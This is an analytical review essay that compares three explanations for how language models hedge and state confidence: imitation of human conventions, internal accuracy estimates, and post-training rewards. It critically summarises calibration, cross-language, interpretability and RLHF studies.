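Models also seem to have picked up people's habit of using round numbers. Percentages in the Pile cluster at multiples of five and ten, and Terranova and colleagues found that the models they tested favoured multiples of five when stating their own confidence. This is good evidence that models copy which numbers people use, but it doesn't show how they choose among those numbers, because a model could form its own estimate and then round it as people do.

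In the prompt experiments, the researchers chose the marker and GPT-3 supplied only the answer, so the 57% does not measure GPT-3's own stated confidence. A smaller experiment came closer to measuring it. The researchers gave GPT-3 about fifty worked examples in which a weakener accompanied the answers to which the model itself had given a probability below 0.5. On new questions, GPT-3 was right on 74% of the answers it hedged and 83% of those it did not. When the examples instead taught it to add a strengthener to its more probable answers, its accuracy was about the same with the strengthener (80%) as without (79%). The hedges were a weak sign that an answer was less likely to be right, but the examples may have taught GPT-3 only which kinds of question call for a hedge.

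Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, inserted markers in newer models, none larger than 12 billion parameters. Their models did not write answers at all. For each of 7,731 facts, the researchers built one sentence per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the probability of each whole sentence and turned the results into a confidence for each candidate:

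confidence(i) = P(sentence i) / Σⱼ P(sentence j)

They then added "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm x% confident that" to every candidate sentence. When the sentences differ only in their last word, the probability of the earlier words cancels out of the fraction, so the marker can change the confidence only by changing how probable "Afghanistan" and "Iran" are as the last word.

The word "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than numerical expressions of doubt such as "I'm 0% confident" did. Kissling and colleagues suggest that models may interpret the numerical phrases less reliably because they are rarer in training text. This would fit the copying view well, but it is still a conjecture.

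They found that "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two instruction-tuned models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models understand these words. Most of the models were overconfident without a marker, so any addition that flattens the probabilities will improve calibration, whatever it means. This might partly explain the benefit of "possibly".

### Hedging by subject and listener

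Ulmer and colleagues examined the markers that models produce themselves. They first counted markers and percentages in human text, using 10,000 news articles, 1,000 papers from the scientific repository arXiv, 50,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The most common markers differed between these kinds of text. The number 100 was exceptionally common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

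The researchers then put exam questions from a range of subjects, 100 from each, to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared how often each marker appeared in the models' answers and in the human text, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It takes every possible pair of markers and counts how many pairs have the same order in both places, meaning that the same marker is the commoner of the two:

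τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ was between 0.33 and 0.53 for markers and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. Ignoring ties, the range for markers means that about two-thirds to three-quarters of the pairs had the same order, compared with the half expected by chance.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The list of markers includes both "may" and "incontrovertibly", and "may" is more common in any kind of English, so any fluent writer would probably produce a positive τ. To show that models copy particular communities, researchers would need to find, for example, that a model's answers on physics match physics papers more closely than they match Reddit comments. The list also counts "will", "should" and "evidence" as strengtheners, although these words often have nothing to do with confidence, and it puts "I believe" in the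 same group.

The experiment on social roles is more informative because it used the same 250 trivia questions in all nine settings. Ulmer and colleagues had the model play, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen at an audience with a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models either gave no sign of their confidence or expressed it in only words or only numbers. In front of the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often used both words and numbers, although the instructions told them to pick one.

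Calibration also changed with the setting. The ECE of stated percentages reached 0.44 in the worst case, and Yule's Y, the score for verbal markers, ranged from 1 (perfect use) to −1 (the reverse). A single empty cell in the two-by-two table is enough to make Y 1 or −1. Suppose a model answers 250 questions, with strengtheners on 150 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and weakeners on the other two, both wrong. Y is 1 because no right answer has a weakener, even though 98 wrong answers have strengtheners.

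People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher rank, so the copying view predicts the result with the monarch. But the prompt stated that the citizen wanted to make the best possible impression, and post-training teaches models to act on such instructions. The deference might therefore come from human conversations in the pretraining text, or from learning to play roles during post-training.

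For the same model, the kind of marker and its calibration also varied by subject. Ulmer and colleagues attribute this partly to biases in the training data. But subjects also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between roles.

Copying can continue after pretraining, because supervised fine-tuning gives the model new text to imitate. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in three of the four, although neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest group in most of the datasets. A model that hedged like its pretraining text could therefore learn a more confident style by imitating its fine-tuning examples.

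### The same questions in different languages

Comparisons between languages come close to a natural experiment, because the model and the question can stay the same while the hedging conventions in the relevant training text change. According to linguistic research summarised in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), Japanese speakers use weakeners by default, while German and Mandarin speakers lean towards strengtheners. English and French speakers mostly prefer moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure".

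The researchers asked GPT-4o 7,494 exam questions in all five languages and told it to include a marker in every answer. Three people per language then rated the certainty the markers conveyed as weak, moderate or strong.

| Language | Typical human markers | GPT-4o's markers | GPT-4o's accuracy | Strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Moderate | 42% strong, 4% weak | 81% | 11% |
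| French | Moderate | 9% weak | 76% | 16% |
| German | Strong | 53% strong | 78% | 15% |
| Japanese | Weak | 59% weak | 77% | 15% |
| Mandarin | Strong | 80% strong | 76% | 18% |

Differences in accuracy cannot explain this pattern. GPT-4o did about equally well in Japanese and Mandarin, yet most of its Japanese markers were weak and four-fifths of its Mandarin markers were strong. It was most accurate in English but used strong markers only about half as often there as in Mandarin.

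The prompts may have contributed to the result. Each contained ten example answers with markers that native speakers had supplied, so some of the local convention came from the prompt rather than from training. But the examples were split evenly between certain and uncertain phrases in every language, so a model that only matched their proportions would not have produced such lopsided results.

Differences between raters are harder to rule out, because each language had its own raters. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various answers conveyed, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower values than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese raters might call a phrase weak or moderate when German raters would call its translation strong. Some of the difference between languages could therefore come from how people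 interpret the phrases, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between Japanese and Mandarin.

The experiment suggests that GPT-4o follows the conventions of a language. But the model had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether it learned those conventions from Japanese web pages or from Japanese examples of how an assistant should answer.

A model that copies a hedge also copies its ambiguity. In a second experiment, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people a hard geography question and only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", then had them choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. English-Japanese bilinguals relied more on the Japanese answers, whichever kind of marker these contained. Readers learn to discount hedges where hedging is ordinary politeness. The researchers also calculated a risk for each language by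 multiplying the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that GPT-4o got wrong. The risk was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English, so the extra hedging in Japanese had not made readers safer.

Terranova and colleagues compared calibration across languages, though they did not measure how often models hedge in each one. Averaged over all their models and measures of confidence, ECE was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. Language still mattered after they controlled for accuracy. If models copy the way people hedge, calibration should differ between languages, but copying would explain the advantage of English only if people who write in English are better calibrated than everyone else. A simpler explanation is that models have far more English to learn from. Rathi and colleagues raise the concern that English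 conventions could carry over into a model's other languages, which would obscure differences between languages and make copying look weaker than it is.

### How much community text a model sees

If models copy the way people hedge, the amount of training text that follows each convention matters. Scientific writing and question-and-answer sites are well represented. The Pile has separate sections for arXiv and Stack Exchange, and research papers are among the 30 sources of *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum probably come from general web crawls, mixed in with other pages.

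It is unclear how many models copy the way people hedge. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's In My Big Data?* that even researchers have a limited understanding of what large training corpora contain. Questioning a model doesn't settle what it was trained on either. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are LLMs being trained using LessWrong text* observed that Claude seems to know about the site but could have learned about it from other pages that mention it.

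Figures for other websites in C4, a filtered web crawl that developers have often used for training, give a sense of scale. CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC* reports that the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission was the 39th-largest source, with 36 million tokens, or 0.02% of the total. *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, by the programmer and blogger Willison, reports that a personal blog supplied 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001%. A forum would have to rank among the forty or so largest sites in C4 to supply even 0.02% of its tokens.

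Suppose a forum supplied about one in every 5,000 sentences of the pretraining text, and its members put a probability on every sentence while nobody else ever used one. A model that reproduced the text faithfully would then state a probability in about one sentence in 5,000. Copying alone could not produce a higher rate across all text, however careful the forum's members were.

If models copy the way people hedge, rationalist conventions would considerably influence how a model continues a prompt that looks like a rationalist forum post. Few sites outside those forums use the heading "Epistemic status", so a model may need only a modest number of examples to learn what usually follows it. Rationalist conventions would have almost no influence on the model's answer to a plain question such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

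The proportions in C4 may not match those in current models' training data. Developers can repeat sources they value and filter out others, and they seldom publish the full mixture. If a developer repeated a forum's posts ten times, the forum's very small share would rise almost tenfold.

### Correlation and cause

The main objection to the case for copying is that a resemblance between human text and model output does not show that one caused the other. The studies may also have examined the wrong text. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain the text they counted was in any model's training data. Zhou and colleagues searched the Pile for habits that might explain GPT-3's behavior, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on its own collection. A defender of copying can reply that habits such as writing "I think" in answers are so widespread that any large sample of English will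 contain them. That is reasonable, but a habit that widespread cannot be traced to a particular community.

Models may also hedge more on the same subjects as people because the questions in those subjects are harder. A model that can estimate how likely it is to be right would hedge more on hard questions, as people do, even if it had learned nothing about when people hedge. The experiments with roles and languages avoid this problem by keeping the questions the same, but all the models in them had been through post-training, which can change hedging for reasons unrelated to pretraining text. For example, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the people who rate models' answers are biased against uncertainty.

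Most of the evidence also concerns only which markers a model uses and how often. A model could learn the phrase "I think" from Stack Exchange, use it about as often as people there do, and still reserve it for the answers it is most likely to get wrong. Another model could use the phrase equally often but at random. Their marker counts would be identical, but only the first model's hedges would help a reader decide what to check. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at which answers each model hedges and whether its hedges correlate with anything inside the model that predicts its mistakes. To show that a model learned to hedge from particular documents, they would have to alter the training text or trace the model's stated confidence back to it.

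## The view that stated confidence draws on the model's own estimate

Researchers have found signals inside language models that predict which answers are wrong. On the own-estimate view, a model's stated confidence draws on such a signal, and human text supplies only the wording of that confidence.

In its strongest form, the view does not require training text to contain any hedges. If a developer deleted every "I think", "probably" and "90% sure" from a corpus before training, the model would still learn that some questions have one likely answer and others have several, because the pretraining loss penalises it for being too sure, or not sure enough, of any token. This would give the model usable information about its own accuracy, though it would have no vocabulary for expressing it.

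There is much better evidence that pretraining produces this information than that models use it when they state their confidence.

### Why predicting text could make answers calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest how pretraining could do this. They measure confidence, as described earlier, by the share of repeated samples that agree in meaning with the most common answer. Pretraining only adjusts the probability of the next token, so it never directly rewards a match between that share and the model's accuracy. They argue that the match arises anyway because a mismatch would leave an easy way to lower the loss.

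Suppose a model gives its leading answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of the leading answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", a little less probable. To do so, multiply the probability of each wording by e^τ, with τ below zero, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If *c* is the confidence and *a* the accuracy, the average loss changes by

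change in loss = log(c·e^τ + 1 − c) − a·τ

For small τ this is roughly (c − a)·τ, so a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ. In the example, the best adjustment brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. When *c* equals *a*, no such adjustment lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule based on its confidence alone can lower the loss by making its leading answers more or less probable.

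The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this one is easy depends on what information the model has before it answers. A model writes one token at a time, so making "It's Paris" less probable may mean changing the probability of "It's", before "Paris" has appeared. To do that, the model needs information in advance about how its answers would be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this information could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but they don't prove that training would lead it to do so.

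The argument predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because that training replaces the cross-entropy loss. It also doesn't predict calibration when a model uses chain-of-thought reasoning to work through a problem before answering, because the model often can't predict its final answer at the outset.

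More than 650 experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, largely supported this. The questions came from two factual datasets and two maths datasets. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained with direct preference optimization was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on maths. When they used it on grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

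Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models have the information that their argument requires. For each of five base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a maths question alone. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

Chain-of-thought may not always do such damage. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of scientific question answering, compared four measures of confidence on 20 models and found that answer consistency remained reliable on complex reasoning tasks. Stated confidence fell within a narrow range, and instruction tuning had pushed token probabilities to extremes.

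These results strongly support the view's claim about pretraining. The argument does not involve hedges, so it applies equally to a corpus with none. But it concerns how often a model gives an answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not study stated confidence. The model is also calibrated to its training text, including the errors, so they would expect poor calibration on questions about common misconceptions.

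### Confidence stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) traced how stated confidence arises inside Gemma 3 27B, one of the lab's open models. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were informative but imperfect, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

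The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for it, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities because a token's activations, the numbers the model computes for it at each layer, depend only on the text up to that point. The line break right after the answer comes before the request, so any confidence information in its activations can't depend on the request.

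The steering experiments used the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence ratings, adding it to or subtracting it from the activations at a single token. This raised or lowered the rating when done at the line break, but had no effect one token later. The effect at the line break was strongest in layers 21–25 of the model's 62. A similar effect appeared in layers 30–35 at the colon before the rating, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon.

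The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore a confidence rating. When they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages, ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer only, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none. Moving line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

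Attention blocking stops information from passing directly between two tokens. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. The rating therefore seems to depend more on information stored at the line break than on information taken directly from the answer. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break made no difference, probably because the information could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

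The stored information is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated it. They obtained most of the same results with a smaller Qwen model and with Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers.

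This is good evidence that the model doesn't make up its rating at the last moment, but weaker evidence that the stored evaluation measures accuracy. The 38% is a share of the variation in the model's stated confidence, not in whether its answers were right. The average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the ratings did. Some of the extra information could be a prediction of how sure people would be. A model that stored such a prediction while reading the answer could produce the same results in all of these experiments.

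Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence affects more than its words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then saw the same questions with an extra option to decline. They declined more often where they had been less confident, and their stated ratings helped predict this even when token probabilities were also taken into account. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. This steering result is less striking because the researchers built the steering direction from the gap between confidence in an answer and confidence in declining. Also, a model that copied people might copy their habit of declining questions when in doubt.

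### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable result with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt each problem 50 times, without mentioning confidence, and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) to predict that success rate from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a problem without solving it.

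Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v* is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have about the same similarity.

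Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. Height and weight have perpendicular axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of directions for accuracy and stated confidence. The strongest correlation between the sets was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36, so the signals are weakly related. After removing ten accuracy directions from the activations, they could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before.

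They then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they set a target with the accuracy probe and steered the model along a confidence direction by the amount that should bring its average rating to that target.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
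| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise the gain as four- to sevenfold, but their figures for individual models, all on maths problems, vary more widely.

The correction shows that the activations contain enough information for a well-calibrated rating. It doesn't show that a model could produce one unaided, since the researchers had fitted the probe to a record of the model's successes and failures. Printing the probe's output would have given users much the same number. A model also doesn't always use the information that researchers can extract from it. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at several tokens where steering had no effect on the rating.

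Another study, *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), points to a fault in the step that produces the number. The researchers worked mainly with two 3-billion-parameter models, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer. They replaced wrong answers with the right ones and selected the cases in which this made the model less confident. In those cases, most of the preference for high numbers came from a small group of components in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74–79% of this preference. Steering the most important components cut the ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. However, a lower ECE doesn't show that the ratings became better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

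### Whether the two results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar argue that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it. Their experimental results conflict less than these descriptions suggest.

Timing explains some of the difference. A student may judge their finished solution fairly well even if they are poor at predicting whether they will solve a problem. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating after the model had answered. In Miao and Ungar's main comparison, the model rated problems it had not attempted, so it had no answer to evaluate.

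Miao and Ungar also asked for a rating and a solution in the same response. For this test, they derived the confidence and accuracy directions from differences between average activations instead of from probes. The cosine similarity between the two directions was as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only gave a rating. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, including any reasoning. At most, the instruction to solve the problem had changed how the model prepared its rating.

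The studies also make different comparisons. Kumaran and colleagues show that a rating draws on a stored evaluation, but not that this evaluation is the model's best information about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar show that better information exists elsewhere in the activations. A model could therefore store a mediocre evaluation of its answer, report it fairly faithfully, and leave the better information unused. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* similarly describes both stated ratings and token probabilities as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise treats the studies as evidence that a signal exists but does not reach the output intact.

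There would be a real conflict if the stored evaluation were unrelated to the accuracy signal in the same model. Measuring both directions at the line break after an answer would test this.

### Whether verbal markers track internal confidence

Chatbot users see hedges more often than confidence ratings. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a single direction in a model's activations controls how uncertain its answers sound. The effect of changing a model's internal features can still depend on the meaning of the text. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers boosted twenty internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. On improbable scenarios, the model's wording became steadily less certain as the boost increased. On probable ones, the wording shifted slightly, and the shift did not grow with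 the boost.

If a model consistently used "perhaps" for answers that are right 90% of the time, readers could learn to interpret it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models for this kind of consistency on seven sets of questions. For each marker, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were right, then used that share as the model's confidence on new questions. The average ECE was 0.08 on questions from the same set and 0.18 on questions from other sets. When the models stated percentages instead, it was 0.17. The ranking of markers hardly carried over from one set to another, with an average correlation of 0.21.

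The success within a set is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model chose its markers at random, each marker's accuracy would be close to the model's overall accuracy on that set. The markers would then predict accuracy well on new questions from the same set and badly on a harder set, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues found. Accuracy did vary between markers within a set, with a standard deviation averaging 20% of the mean. But for markers with a true accuracy of 70% that appear only ten times, the minimum in the study, chance alone would produce a spread of about 21%. When the researchers required at least 100 appearances, the spread was 12%, nearly twice what chance would produce at that number, so the choice of marker carries some information, though not much.

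Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared uncertainty markers with the model's consistency instead of its accuracy. They defined internal confidence in a sentence as the share of repeated samples that did not contradict it, and averaged this over all sentences containing a given marker. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they used a marker's average to predict internal confidence on new questions, the error was 0.08 to 0.16 for questions from the same set, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from other sets.

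Most of the models that Liu and Cohan report in detail were fairly consistent about whether to hedge, but much less consistent about which hedge to use. When they counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the ranking of markers was far more stable than in the earlier study, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although one small Qwen model showed no drop.

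Telling a model in the prompt that it has good access to its own uncertainty can bring its hedges closer to how people interpret them. But in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested this way, it made the internal confidence levels of different markers more alike.

### What the view leaves for convention

Even a model with a good internal estimate has to put it into words, and hedging conventions could strongly affect that step. Suppose a model's estimates are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, each on a quarter of the questions, and all are perfectly calibrated. The model's wording determines how much of this information reaches the reader.

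| What the model writes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "90%", "70%", "50%" or "30%" | 0 | 0.76 |
| "95%", "90%", "85%" or "80%" | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| No hedge for the two higher estimates, "I think" for the two lower | – | 0.71 |
| Always "The answer is X" | – | 0.50 |

Wording can't raise the AUROC above 0.76 here, because it can't add information that the estimate lacks. It can still lose some of the estimate's information or attach the wrong numbers to it. A community that writes explicit probabilities gives a model a finer scale than one whose writers only choose whether to hedge. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that current models make little use of a finer scale when they hedge in words.

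Training can change how a model turns its own estimate into stated confidence, with little effect on accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* was its stated confidence. This reward equals the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier score, so on average the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. After training, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. An analysis of the activations suggested that training had mostly sharpened a confidence signal already present in the model and changed how the late layers turned it into a number. However, the reward depended on whether the model's own answers were right, which is information that forum posts don't contain.

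Pretraining might still connect a model's stated confidence to its own estimate, and the copying view helps explain how. Obscure facts tend to leave both people and models unsure, so a model's own uncertainty helps predict whether an author would write "I think". A model that learned to predict hedges could come to rely on that uncertainty. Its hedges would then reflect its own estimate, on a scale learned from people's writing.

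How confident a model sounds can also change separately from its accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar built their steering direction by giving a model the same problems with instructions either to assume it was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. In Llama, steering moved average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. Directions from base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions, so pretraining had already given the models a way to sound more or less sure.

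Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether an instruction to respond "uncertainly" changes the model's stored evaluation or only how the model puts it into words. The same question applies to a prompt that resembles a rationalist forum post.

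## The view that later training decides how models hedge

On the later-training view, chatbots get their hedging habits from post-training. Pretraining may teach a model who writes "I think" and when, but human raters, reward models and automatic graders then score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If wording affects the scores even slightly, the wording will shift over many thousands of updates. Few people use a model before post-training, and afterwards little may remain of the hedging conventions in its pretraining text.

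The strongest form of this view implies that two models with different pretraining text but identical post-training would hedge alike. It also implies that one base model could become a cautious assistant or a brash one, depending on what its developer rewarded. Most of the evidence comes from comparing base models with their post-trained versions, since several developers publish both.

### From weakeners to strengtheners

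The best-known evidence concerns models from 2023 and earlier. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 differently worded prompts. The models rarely used an epistemic marker unless the prompt asked for one. Averaged over the prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% contained a weakener. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with weakeners, so the markers carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

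The researchers then ran the same prompts on earlier stages of some of the models. OpenAI's GPT-3 family included a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version trained on human feedback. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained on human feedback used more strengtheners. This suggests that human feedback, rather than supervised fine-tuning, caused the change. Meta's LLaMA-2 base models also used more weakeners, and most of their chat versions used more strengtheners, though the smallest chat version still used more weakeners. But the chat versions had been through both kinds of training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

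To see why human feedback might have this effect, the researchers tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It scored replies to questions about capital cities, which were based on 30 common phrasings such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and those with weakeners −1.86.

They also counted markers in the chosen and rejected texts of four preference datasets that had gone into the reward model's training.

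| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners and strengtheners were both slightly rarer in the texts annotators chose, so annotators had no general preference for expressions of certainty. In direct comparisons, they preferred weakeners 8% less often than strengtheners and 9% less often than plain text. *Relying on the Unreliable* concludes that annotators are biased against uncertainty.

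The datasets alone don't establish this. In the same study, the models' hedged answers were right much less often than their confident ones. If that was also true of the texts in the datasets, annotators who cared only about accuracy would have rejected hedged texts more often.

The high score for plain statements matters because readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that drops its hedges will sound confident even if it never adds "certainly". In another part of the study, 25 people saw only the opening of each answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when it had a strengthener, and about as often when it had no marker. They looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it had a weakener.

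Overconfidence also had lasting effects. In the first 20 questions of a 50-question game, one group of players saw five wrong answers with strengtheners. After the markers became reliable, these players were still only 86% accurate in deciding when to rely on the model. Another group saw five right answers with weakeners and recovered to 98%.

### How a reward changes the mix

In the usual form of RLHF, training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. The best compromise multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

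new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially hedges 40% of its answers and strengthens 10%. If we use the OpenAssistant averages as the rewards and set β to 1, we get the following.

| Style of answer | Before training | Reward | Factor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 4.03 | 56.3 | 99.0% |
| Strengthener | 10% | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.8% |
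| Weakener | 40% | −1.86 | 0.16 | 0.2% |

Weakeners start out four times as common as strengtheners and end up about a quarter as common. This is the same reversal as in GPT-3, along with a general loss of markers. The sizes are only illustrative, because they depend on β and real training usually stops before reaching the best compromise.

The rewards in this example are the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Training on them would remove hedges from wrong answers as readily as from right ones, so readers would lose nearly all of their warnings about possible errors.

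### Newer tests of reward and confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used a better test of reward models, changing only the confidence score attached to each answer. All the reward models tested favoured high confidence, some much more than others. The quality of the answers can't explain this preference, because the answers were identical, but it might explain how the bias arose if confident texts in the training data tended to be better. The study also found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on all five of its question sets, which ranged from counting objects to grade-school maths.

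In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, the average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, although tuning had made the models slightly more accurate. Adding the chat template, which marks who wrote each message, raised the ECE to 0.22, so most of the loss in calibration came from the tuning.

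The tuned versions were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked for confidence in percentages or words. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of both, but they used a different task. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate four options in turn, only one of which was correct. A model that called every option certain would have an ECE of 0.75, and the smaller tuned Gemma model scored 0.71 for percentages. A high ECE on this test may therefore partly reflect a tendency to endorse any answer that appears in the prompt.

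In a second experiment, the researchers placed an answer in either the user's message or the assistant's reply, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated percentages and 27 when they gave verbal ratings. Knowledge can't explain the difference, because the question and answer were the same in both cases. Post-training is a plausible cause, since it teaches a model to play an assistant. But people tend to defend their own claims, and a model could have learned to do the same from pretraining text.

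Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that post-training can move stated probabilities in opposite directions in different families of models. They wrote 60 short scenarios and asked each model for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score is

skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

A model that gives a student a 70% chance of passing an exam and a 45% chance of not passing has a skew of +15.

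Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew "optimism", and 14 of the 16 models in their main test had one. But the formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so a model that gave 45% for passing and 70% for not passing would also score +15. By itself, a positive skew shows only that, averaged over good and bad outcomes, a model overstates the chance of whichever outcome the question names.

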